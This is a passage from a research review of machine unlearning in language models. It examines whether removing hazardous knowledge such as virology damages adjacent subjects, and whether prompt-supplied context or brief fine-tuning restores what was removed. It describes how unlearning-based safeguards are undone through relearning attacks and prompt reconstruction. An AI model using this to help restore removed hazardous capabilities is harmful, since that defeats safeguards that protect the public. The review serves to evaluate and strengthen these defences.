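*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to information in a user's prompt. Suppose a developer removes everything a model knows about tigers. The model still knows what "cat", "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can restore the concept by explaining that a tiger is a big, striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove a concept like "striped", which the model also needs for zebras. Even a model that had never seen the word "tiger" would understand the explanation, so better unlearning cannot solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also screen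 a model's inputs and outputs. Their argument is a thought experiment, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

### How much a model can rebuild in practice

Models don't always draw the conclusions that their knowledge allows. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models that learned separate invented facts through fine-tuning. They recalled each fact perfectly and could combine two of them when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to combine them immediately. For example, a model might know who Anna's husband is and where that man was born, but be unable to say straight away where Anna's husband was born.

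This offers little protection, because users can usually let a model reason in writing. The weakness may also be temporary. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes it to the form in which fine-tuning stores a fact. When the researchers changed that form, models combined the new facts more often than they combined facts they already knew.

A more lasting obstacle is that many facts don't follow from anything else. In Wu and colleagues' data, a model can't deduce from the rules about families that Sloane Lee was born in 1908. Laboratory work involves many such facts, such as the conditions a cell culture needs, which researchers often find by trial and error. A model trained only on textbooks could suggest plausible conditions but be unable to tell which ones work. Finding flaws in software is different because the code contains most of the information a model needs, and the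 model can often test its guesses by running the code.

A model that can rebuild a procedure may still make too many mistakes for the result to be useful. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and the model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It then gets the whole procedure right about 35 per cent of the time, and a user without expertise may be unable to tell which attempts are wrong. If the chance for each step rises to 99 per cent, the model gets the whole procedure right about 90 per cent of the time. A limit that relies on such mistakes could therefore fail after a fairly small improvement in reasoning, so a developer would need to test it again on every new model.

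A limit can also be worthwhile if it only makes misuse harder. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the removed subject. *Deep Ignorance* also addresses the problem of users supplying the missing text in a prompt, noting that someone who can search for that text could use it without the model. This reply is good when the missing piece is a fact, but poor when the user supplies something easy and the model does the hard part. For example, anyone can describe what they want malicious software to do, but writing it takes skill.

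### Facts and general skills

These replies apply much better to facts than to general skills. According to Barez and colleagues, the effects of particular training examples are relatively easy to remove, knowledge spread over many texts is harder, and capabilities are hardest because no identifiable set of examples produced them. Barez and colleagues therefore consider unlearning more promising for deleting personal data than for controlling capabilities.

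*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", calls an ability a "derived capability" if it plausibly came from the forget set but extends beyond the examples there. One such ability is a way of reasoning learned from worked solutions. A model could stop answering questions about the solutions and still reason in the way it learned from them.

The direct evidence that facts and reasoning can be separated is weak. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) suggests that a model can lose facts and keep its reasoning, but its evidence comes from 15 facts and a model with half a billion parameters. Its theory also assumes a relationship between the gradients for recalling facts and those for reasoning, and that relationship is what a developer would need to find out. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) tries to remove whole skills, and acknowledges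 that removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it would need a finer analysis.

Advanced virology includes facts about particular viruses and the results of particular experiments, as well as general skills such as designing an experiment or working out why one failed. Removing the facts should do little damage to the rest of biology, and the model can't easily work most of them out again. The general skills are used throughout experimental biology, so a limit on virology either leaves them intact or makes the model worse at other subjects too.

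The company can estimate how much of the target is of each kind before it trains a full-sized model. It could train a small model without virology texts, let it write out its reasoning, and score it separately on virology questions that need recall and on those that need experimental design. If the small model does well on either type, removing virology texts won't remove that ability from the full-sized model. A low score is weaker evidence that removal will work, because a larger model may reason well enough to answer questions the small one missed.

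## Whether similarity predicts the damage done by unlearning

A small model trained without virology can give some idea of what a full-sized one would lose. Unlearning tests forecasts more directly, because researchers can unlearn many subjects from copies of the same finished model with little compute. They can measure how similar the target is to each retained subject, unlearn the target, and see which subjects got worse. Several groups did versions of this in 2025 and 2026. Most found more damage in subjects close to the target, but they disagree about which measurements predict it.

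### The same two subjects in six models

To test whether entanglement inside a model causes damage at all, Wybitul and colleagues varied the model and kept the data and unlearning method fixed. Earlier studies had kept the model fixed and varied the data or the method, so either could have explained their results.

Each of their six models has 254 million parameters and was trained on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the text. The adjacent domains were medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The retain set was everything else.

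In every layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. They used a form of gradient routing to steer biology into these components, and switched the components off while the model processed a tenth of the other articles. The six models trained this way for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of their steps. The researchers didn't delete the reserved components afterwards, because they only wanted models in which biology was separated to different degrees.

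To check the separation, they recorded the final layer's average activity on passages from each domain, which gives one cloud of points per domain. They compared the clouds with three measures:

- The variance entanglement score is Zhao and colleagues' measure of how much two sets overlap.
- Maximum mean discrepancy measures how much the two distributions of points differ overall.
- Sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over random directions.

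By all three measures, biology became less similar to the other subjects as the share of special training rose. The largest change came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the six models are closer to two groups of three than to six evenly spaced steps.

The researchers then unlearned biology from every model with three methods:

- Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, especially on words the model predicts confidently, while training on retained text.
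- Weight divergence regularisation trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes a middle layer's activity on biology text in random directions, while holding its activity on retained text in place.

The table compares the most entangled model with the best-separated ones, at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

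| Method | Damage to retained text in the most entangled model | Damage to adjacent text |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error bars | Same order, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

A company removing virology would care most about the adjacent column, since none of the methods trained on adjacent text to protect it. RMU did by far the least damage, so its unclear result there may only mean that the differences were too small to detect. Weight divergence never uses the biology text, so it may benefit less from having biology in a separate place. The model with 20 per cent special training didn't fit the trend. Under RMU, it did about as well on retained text as the well-separated models.

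Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement without changing other things. Their training also concentrated biology in a few components and taught the model to work without them. An unlearning method might do less damage because it can disable those components, however much the subjects overlap elsewhere. They trained only one model at each level and repeated only the unlearning. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found that entanglement could vary with the random seed alone, so a second set of six models might give somewhat different ratios.

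The experiment is good evidence that a model's internal organisation affects the damage done by unlearning. But it compares one pair of subjects across several models, so it doesn't test the forecast a company needs, which covers many pairs of subjects in one model.

### Damage near the forgotten examples

Dolgova and Stich studied which retained examples suffer within a single model. They began with linear regression, where they could calculate the answer. Suppose a developer unlearns one example with features $x_f$ by gradient ascent. Each step multiplies the model's error on that example by $1 + 2\eta\|x_f\|^2$, where η is the step size. It also changes the error on a retained example $x_q$ by $2\eta\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$ times the error on the forgotten one. The average extra squared error on the retained example, compared with a model retrained without the forgotten one, is approximately

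$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \, K\sigma^2$$

Here σ² is the label noise, and *K* depends on the steps and the forgotten example but not on the retained one. A retained example with half the overlap is therefore damaged a quarter as much.

This formula suggests why gradient alignment might fail to predict damage. In linear regression, an example's gradient is proportional to its features multiplied by its error, so the dot product of two gradients has both errors as factors. In a well-fitted model the errors are mostly noise, so the dot products average out to about zero, even for examples with similar features. The damage doesn't average out this way because it depends on the square of the overlap.

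Dolgova and Stich then unlearned half the pictures of couches from an image classifier with 100 classes. The table shows how many percentage points lower its accuracy was than that of a classifier retrained without those pictures.

| Method | All retained training pictures | Retained pictures of couches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.3 | 33.1 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Random labels | 5.3 | 11.4 |
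| Further training on retained pictures | 5.8 | 4.5 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the forgotten examples changed the weights and reverses that change. It looks almost harmless on average, but it misclassifies a quarter of the retained couches. The method in the last row did slightly less harm to couches than to pictures in general, so damage doesn't have to concentrate near the target.

The couch example is an extreme case of similarity, because the forgotten and retained pictures belong to the same class. The pattern also appeared between classes. After Dolgova and Stich made a classifier of handwritten digits unlearn the digit nine, its accuracy fell most on the digits it represented most similarly to nine.

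For language models, there is less evidence about individual facts. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) took facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. They chose some facts about a subject for the model to unlearn and others for it to keep, whose answers were more than three links away from the forgotten answer. For example, a model might have to forget which prize a scientist won but remember where the scientist was born.

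After unlearning, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.75 on the quarter of retained questions that it represented most similarly to the forgotten ones, and 0.85 on the least similar quarter. These figures don't show how far the probability fell, so the similar questions may have been harder from the start. The probability may also not decrease steadily as similarity increases. Dahal and colleagues report an average of 0.852 over all the retained questions for Llama 3 8B. If the quarters come from the same run, the middle half averaged about 0.90, higher than the least similar quarter.

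Their data also show that distance in a database isn't the same as distance in a model. The retained answers were all several links away in the database, but the retained and forgotten questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 inside the model. A company therefore can't assume that two subjects are far apart in its model just because a textbook puts them in different chapters.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the damage as local. Its unlearning method therefore trains more often on retained examples close to the forget set.

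### Forecasting damage from the texts alone

Su and colleagues came closest to a real test of forecasting. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using gradient ascent and two gentler methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and UNDIAL. They evaluated every unlearned model on all ten topics, which gives a 100-by-100 table of damage for each model and method.

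In all six combinations of model and method, the average damage was greatest on the forget set, smaller on other passages from the same topic, and smallest on other topics. The table shows the results for Llama after gradient ascent.

| Evaluated on | Perplexity multiplied by | Fall in multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 9.3 points |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 3.6 points |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 2.9 points |

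Perplexity rose much more on the same topic than on others, but accuracy fell only 0.7 points more on the same topic. So a company could forecast the ranking of perplexity damage well and still learn little about which subjects its users would find the model worse at.

To predict the damage, Su and colleagues fitted regressions to 80 features of the texts, such as their length, their vocabulary, and their positions in the space of a small, separate embedding model. The strongest single feature was the distance between the centres of the two sets. The farther apart they were, the less damage there was. On Llama, the rank correlations between predicted and actual damage for topics left out of the fitting were:

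| Method | Distance between centres only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Su and colleagues also report correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL in what they describe as the same kind of test, but the lower figures are safer to rely on.

Even those figures may overstate how useful the regressions would be to a company. The table of damage includes both pairs from the same topic and pairs from different topics, and a predictor could do fairly well just by telling the two kinds apart. A company already knows that virology is closer to immunology than to law. It needs to know whether unlearning virology would damage immunology or cell biology more, and results from ten topics that are as different as possible from one another can't show that.

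Some topics were also more easily damaged than others no matter which set the researchers removed, just as Global-MMLU scores rose after training on almost anything. The held-out test leaves out one topic's forget sets, but the regression may still have been fitted to results on most of the evaluation sets and learned which ones are easily damaged.

### The spread of the forget set

Patil and colleagues looked for properties of the forget set that predict damage. They sorted short factual questions into topics, unlearned one topic at a time from Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded the model's internal activity on the questions. The more this activity varied within a topic, the worse the model did afterwards on questions it should still have been able to answer (a correlation of −0.71). The model's confidence on the forget set was almost uncorrelated with the damage (−0.02), as was the similarity between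 the forget set's gradients and those of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions (−0.02).

These correlations seem to come from very few points. Patil and colleagues describe seven topics. If each supplied one point, the 95 per cent confidence interval for −0.71 would run from about −0.95 to +0.08. The interval for −0.02 would run from about −0.76 to +0.74, so the gradient result would be almost no evidence either way. The comparison is also uneven, because they tested variance against a combined score on retained questions but gradient similarity against the fall in MMLU. *How Hard Can It Be?* found that damage rose with the gradient dot product, though its researchers had deliberately mixed retained data into the forget set.

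The evidence for variance is better because Patil and colleagues also changed the variance of the forget set. They dropped its most unusual tenth and unlearned the rest. This improved their measure of the balance between forgetting and retained performance from 0.343 to 0.387, while unlearning a random subset improved it only to 0.353. The model also largely forgot the dropped questions.

However, variance is a single number for each forget set, so a company can't use it to predict which retained subjects are at risk. It may be more useful for deciding what to include in the forget set. Unlearning a set that mixes viral genetics, laboratory methods and the history of epidemics would probably do more damage than unlearning one limited to viral genetics.

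Su and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their regression, unlearning did more damage when the passages in the forget set were more similar to each other. One possible reason is that they divided the damage by the amount of forgetting, whereas Patil and colleagues compared topics after the same number of passes through the data. Another is that individual coefficients are unreliable in a regression with 80 overlapping features.

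### When the unlearning method reverses the relation

A measurement can also predict opposite results under different unlearning methods. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) tested which target facts four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters still recalled after unlearning, using questions about Harry Potter and about US senators. They scored each question by how closely the people and things it names are connected to the domain's main figures, based on which names appear together in the source texts.

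Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method trained the models to give generic answers, and the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other method, which combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs, made the correlations negative in all eight combinations of model and domain, from −0.14 to −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent repeatedly disturbs the weights behind a well-connected fact because many of the target facts share those weights.

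If that is right, gradient ascent should also do the most damage to retained facts that use the same weights. The study doesn't test this, because it measures only recall of the target facts.

The score also depends partly on how a question is worded. Shah and colleagues reworded questions to name more people or things, which raised the score, and recall rose from 11 to 69 per cent under the generic-answer method, but an extra name can also be a clue to the answer. Some of their results conflict with the negative correlations. Questions that appealed to authority ("As a Hogwarts records official, can you confirm...") had the highest average scores, yet after gradient ascent all the models answered them correctly more often than plain ones, by 5 to 17 percentage points.

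### Why the predictors disagree

| Predictor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separation inside the model (Wybitul and colleagues) | One pair of subjects in six models | About 4 times less damage in separated models under two methods, 1.3 times under a third |
| Similarity to forgotten pictures (Dolgova and Stich) | Pictures in one classifier | Under gradient ascent, a loss of 33.1 points in the same class and 1.3 overall |
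| Similarity to forgotten questions (Dahal and colleagues) | Individual facts | Answer probability of 0.75 for the most similar quarter and 0.85 for the least similar |
| Features of the texts (Su and colleagues) | 100 forget sets from ten topics | Rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.59 on Llama |
| Spread of the forget set (Patil and colleagues) | A few topics | Correlation of −0.71 with retained performance |
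| Gradient similarity (Patil and colleagues) | A few topics | Correlation of −0.02 with the fall in MMLU |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how broadly each study measured damage. Similarity can predict which individual facts or pictures will be damaged, because a few are very close to the target and most are not. Averaging over a whole domain mixes the close ones with the rest. If Dolgova and Stich had measured only overall accuracy, they would have seen a 1.3-point loss instead of the 33-point loss. MMLU covers so many subjects that its overall score could hide severe damage to one of them, which may be another reason gradient similarity failed to predict the drop in MMLU scores.

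The layer where similarity is measured matters too. Patil and colleagues measured variance in the second-to-last layer but edited the seventh. Wybitul and colleagues measured separation in the last of 16 layers, while RMU edited the fifth to seventh. Two subjects could overlap heavily in the edited layers but look separate near the output.

Measurements on text can reflect how subjects are related, but not how a particular model has organised them. Wybitul and colleagues' six models all learned from the same articles, so these measurements would predict the same damage in each, but the actual damage differed by as much as a factor of four.

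Unlearning methods differ greatly in how much they change a model. In Su and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by almost 13, while the gentler methods multiplied it by at most 1.65 in either model. When a method changes a model so little, differences in damage between retained subjects may be too small to rank reliably. A company should therefore test any predictor with the unlearning method it plans to use.

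### Using overlap to guide removal

A measurement that can't forecast damage may still help to reduce it. *Where, What, and How to Forget*, from November 2026, presents a method called LOCUS that measures overlap in order to avoid it. LOCUS works in three stages:

1. Write pairs of prompts that share a topic but differ in whether their intent is hazardous. Swap the model's internal activity between the two prompts, one component at a time, and select the components where this most changes its ability to answer hazardous questions.
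2. Within those components, find the directions that distinguish hazardous prompts from harmless ones, and measure how much they overlap with directions used for retained abilities. Remove only the part that doesn't overlap.
3. Continue unlearning with gradient steps restricted to the selected components, after removing the part of each step that would affect retained abilities.

On the model Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, from 62.1 to 38.9 per cent. The model kept 95.8 per cent of its performance on general tests. Gradient ascent on all the weights lowered WMDP accuracy to 39.8 per cent but kept only 87.4 per cent of general performance.

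Most of this advantage seems to come from choosing which components to edit, not from measuring overlap. With accuracy on WMDP at about 43 per cent, edits limited to the selected components kept 94.8 per cent of general performance, and also avoiding the overlapping directions raised this to 95.7 per cent. Avoiding overlap helped more when unlearning was stronger. But the general tests cover many subjects, so they show little about whether LOCUS protects adjacent fields such as immunology.

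### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared a transfer matrix with unlearning damage over many pairs of capabilities. The predictors in these experiments were distances, spreads and gradients, not measured transfer. There is therefore no direct evidence that a transfer matrix can predict which subjects a company can unlearn safely.

Su and colleagues have produced half of the data for such a study. Someone could produce the other half by training a copy of each original model on each of the 100 forget sets and measuring how its performance on the other sets changes. Transfer would have to predict damage better than the distance between the texts, which can be computed without any training. It would also have to rank pairs from different topics correctly, after allowing for topics that are easily damaged whatever the developer removes.

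Both models have probably already learned these Wikipedia passages, so more training on them might change little, and the matrix could be mostly noise. A better version would start with small models trained without the ten topics, measure transfer while the models learn those topics, and then unlearn them one at a time.

Even a successful forecast of unlearning damage would save little computation, because filling in one row of a transfer matrix takes one fine-tuning run, and unlearning a subject takes roughly the same. A company that wants to know whether unlearning virology will damage its model's knowledge of immunology can try it on a copy of the model. A forecast would be much more useful for data filtering, where every trial requires training a new model, but success at predicting unlearning damage wouldn't show that the same forecast works for filtering.

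## What relearning after unlearning reveals

A company that makes a model unlearn virology also needs to know whether later fine-tuning could restore the capability, deliberately or by accident. Researchers test this by briefly training an unlearned model and checking whether the target capability returns. Since 2024, they have often found that it returns quickly. This could be because the capability is entangled with what the model kept, or because the unlearning never removed it.

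### Two explanations of fast relearning

A model may relearn a capability quickly because unlearning only suppressed it, leaving most of what the model needs for it in the weights. Or unlearning may have removed the capability, but the capabilities the model kept help it relearn quickly. For example, knowing general biology might help it relearn virology. Only the second explanation involves entanglement between subjects.

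The speed of relearning can't distinguish the two. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) criticise relearning time as a measure because it lacks a reliable baseline. The never-trained model can provide one if the company can afford to train it. For example, if the unlearned model needs 50 training steps to regain its old virology score, the company can give the baseline the same training and compare their scores.

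If the never-trained model needs 60 steps, the unlearned model has almost no advantage over it. The unlearning worked about as well as it could, but fine-tuning can soon undo it, because a model that knows the rest of biology learns virology quickly. A better unlearning method wouldn't help. The company would have to remove some other biology knowledge too, or control who can fine-tune the model.

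If the never-trained model needs 5,000 steps, the unlearned model learns a hundred times faster. That advantage must come from what remains of its earlier virology training. The subjects may be quite separable, and the company should try another method before giving up. Other results are possible too:

| Steps for the unlearned model | Steps for the never-trained baseline | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
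| 50 | 60 | Virology is gone but quick to relearn |
| 50 | 5,000 | Virology was only suppressed |
| 4,800 | 5,000 | Virology is gone and slow to relearn |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | Unlearning damaged the model |

Even the first row doesn't prove that biology is responsible, since virology might be easy for any language model to learn. Training a third model without either subject would settle this. If that model needed 5,000 steps to learn virology and the never-trained baseline needed 60, the difference would come from biology.

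Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In one experiment, a model with 100 million parameters learned English and Korean, and Korean was the target. In another, a model learned the four operations of arithmetic, and multiplication and division were the target. Each experiment also had a baseline model that was never trained on the target. Lee and colleagues trained the full model to copy the baseline's outputs until the two made almost identical predictions, which would be the best possible unlearning if only outputs mattered. They then trained both models on the target for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The full model regained the target much faster than the baseline learned it.

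The two models behaved almost identically before this training, so their retained abilities can't explain the difference. A network with random starting weights that also copied the baseline's outputs learned the target about as slowly as the baseline, so the full model's advantage came from its old weights. The arithmetic result is especially informative because addition is plausibly a prerequisite for multiplication. The baseline could already add, yet it learned to multiply more slowly than the model that had previously been able to multiply.

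A company therefore can't tell from a model's answers whether a capability is gone. Training a fresh network to copy an unlearned model's outputs made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as for the baseline. Lee and colleagues reduced the compute needed by starting from a partly randomised version of the unlearned model instead. At its strongest setting, this method matched the baseline's resistance to relearning with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute for retraining, which is still a lot for a large model.

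### Which training text brings a capability back

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed that a small amount of loosely related text, some of it public, could restore answers that a model had unlearned. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books and then trained it on passages that never name Hermione Granger. The model began giving her name as an answer again. Those passages couldn't have taught it the name, so the name must have survived the unlearning. Results from training on public background articles are harder to interpret, because background can help a model work out an answer it doesn't remember.

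The paper introducing BLUR, a later benchmark, reported that text closer to the target's topic restored more of the unlearned knowledge. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so some models got more training than others. When they gave every model the same number of steps and recorded its best score along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text worked about as well as descriptions of the character. A company therefore has less reason to estimate how durable a limit is from how closely the subjects are related.

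Yoon and colleagues then separated the topic of a question from its form. They used a model that had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of them. The test was whether it would give those authors' full names again. One training set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. A second set asked for the full names of different authors. They measured similarity in form as

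$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other, and the denominator is the length of the longer text. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about other authors' names and 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent to unlearn authors' names, prolonged training on text containing those names did not restore them, but a few steps of training on other authors' names did. The unlearning had apparently taught the model not to answer a certain kind of question, and practice with such questions reversed this. When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the model forgot faster and its answers were harder to restore.

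If training on biology questions quickly restores a model's virology score after unlearning, the reason may be that the biology questions and the virology test share a format. The company could check by training another copy of the model on law questions in that format. If the law questions restore the score just as well, the recovery isn't evidence that virology is entangled with biology.

Xu, Yue and colleagues also compared related and unrelated text in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026). They used gradient ascent to make the model Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and code in 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 per cent to zero. They then trained it on three kinds of text, in amounts up to the size of the forget set. The table shows its accuracy on the forget set after this training.

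| Amount of training text | Forget set | Retained text from the same domain | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Training on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the accuracy, while training on the same amount of other text restored almost none. With larger amounts, text from the same domain restored only 5 to 10 points more than unrelated text. Relatedness could explain at most that gap, and some of it may come from similar form.

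The recovery from training on unrelated text looks large mainly because the model started at zero accuracy. Even a model never trained on the forget set would predict many of the words in its abstracts and programs, so a model that gets nothing right has lost much more than the forget set. In a slightly gentler unlearning run, accuracy on retained text also fell, from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent. Most of the recovery was therefore probably a return of general ability. The comparison doesn't include a model never trained on the forget set, so it can't show how much of that set's content came back.

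### Relearning some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger found a way to detect suppression without measuring relearning time. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. The fact is gone only if the unlearned weights would not be predictably different had the true answer been 1949. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

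where *Y* is the answer, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they test for it indirectly:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
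3. Retrain it on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining doesn't teach the tested facts, so if the model recovers them, they were still in its weights. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, choosing settings that lowered its accuracy on retained questions by at most 5 per cent. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models after retraining reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

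That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because the test was multiple choice. If the original model scored 65 per cent, 88 per cent of that would be 57. Guessing among four answers would score about 25, so the model would have kept 32 of its 40 points above chance, or about 80 per cent.

They also checked that the retraining wasn't teaching the answers. They invented random birthdays for made-up people, then retrained a model that had never seen any of them on some of the birthdays and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2 per cent, close to guessing.

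In one test, they sorted exam questions into ten categories with little information in common, unlearned five, and retrained the model on four of those five. The model also recovered its knowledge of the fifth. A better explanation than entanglement between the subjects is that unlearning hid all five in a similar way, so reversing it for four also reversed it for the fifth.

Facts taught by fine-tuning were harder to recover after two of the three unlearning methods, which kept the recovery rate for the invented birthdays below 35 per cent. Experiments with invented facts, including Yoon and colleagues' work on fictional authors, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for what a model learned in pretraining.

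The design works for facts but not for general skills. As Deeb and Roger point out, it can't test whether a model has lost the ability to program, because programming is hard to divide into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others. The same applies to the general skills within virology.

### Methods that resist relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used Deeb and Roger's design to compare unlearning methods, and proposed an explanation for why relearning is often so fast. A model's internal activity on the forget set varies mostly along a few dominant directions, which many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activity along those directions, and retraining on similar text easily reverses such changes. With a simplified linear model, they estimate that *T* steps of retraining reverse the following share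 of the change along direction *k*:

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activity along that direction and *c* is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time retraining has reversed 99 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed less than 5 per cent along the second.

Their method, MCU, therefore ignores the dominant directions when it calculates the unlearning loss. They combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from each weight update. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on cybersecurity questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. The basic methods are RMU, which Wybitul and colleagues also used, and MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of some layers away from their original directions.

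| Method | Target accuracy after unlearning | Target accuracy after retraining | General accuracy (MMLU) after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

RMU and the full combination reduce target accuracy to about the same level, so a company that tested only the unlearned models would think they had forgotten equally well. After retraining, the RMU model is almost back to its original score, while the model unlearned with the full combination is only a few points above guessing. The combination also preserves general accuracy much better.

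All the methods were tested with the same starting model, questions and retraining, so the subject matter can't explain why accuracy after retraining ranged from 31.6 to 55.8 per cent. Earlier studies that found fast relearning may have mostly measured the weakness of their unlearning methods.

Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU lowered the final score by a further 5.6 points. Xiao and colleagues also report that adding MCU reduced the rise during retraining from 17.0 points to 5.7, but this exaggerates MCU's contribution because the model with CIR alone started below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. That model may have retained the right answers to some questions but systematically selected wrong ones.

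If a model resists one kind of retraining, that also doesn't prove the knowledge was removed, because the unlearning method might only make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger tested a model that its developers had designed to resist fine-tuning, and it recovered its accuracy once they tried a wide enough range of training settings. Their experiment also doesn't show how quickly a model would learn from text that does teach the target knowledge, where retained knowledge of biology would help.

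### Resistance that is really damage

A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has broken it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B and put 11 of the resulting versions through the same relearning test. The targets were the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. For adjacent domains they used exam questions in virology, college biology and computer security. The versions fell into three groups:

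| Group | Fall in target accuracy | Fall in adjacent accuracy | Points regained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged (3 methods) | −0.5 to 0.6% | 0 to 1.6% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but still working (5 methods) | 9 to 54% | 7 to 49% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed (3 methods) | 55 to 59% | 57 to 59% | 0 to 1.2 |

The falls are percentages of the original accuracy. The last group regained almost nothing, which would look like strong resistance to someone who measured only the target. But these models had lost at least as much accuracy in the adjacent domains as on the target, and had also declined sharply on general subjects. A never-trained baseline would reveal this damage, because it would learn the target faster than the damaged models.

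Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for an internal sign of how much a model would recover. They measured how far unlearning had changed the model's Fisher information on the target text, the same kind of weight sensitivity that Task2Vec uses. Larger changes tended to go with more recovery, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65 over the 11 versions (p = 0.03). The evidence is limited because all 11 are versions of one model. The correlation also partly reflects the three nearly unchanged versions, which had forgotten almost nothing and so had almost nothing to regain.

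The same problem affects the five working versions. One method had lowered target accuracy by 9 per cent and another by 54 per cent, so the resulting versions had very different amounts to recover. Dividing the points regained by the points lost would give a fairer measure. Even then, a company could use a measurement taken after unlearning to decide which version to distrust, but not to determine which subjects are separable.

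Xu and colleagues used a different internal measure, the average distance that unlearning moved the activity in each layer. For Yi-6B, large distances predicted permanent damage. After the harshest gradient ascent, the average distance was 133, and retraining on the forget set restored accuracy to only 2 per cent. After gentler runs, the distance was about 10, and accuracy returned to about 80 per cent. But the distances aren't comparable between unlearning methods. In a version of Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent produced a distance of 2.6 and accuracy recovered to 77 per cent, while another method produced a smaller distance, 1.3, but accuracy recovered to only 44 per cent.

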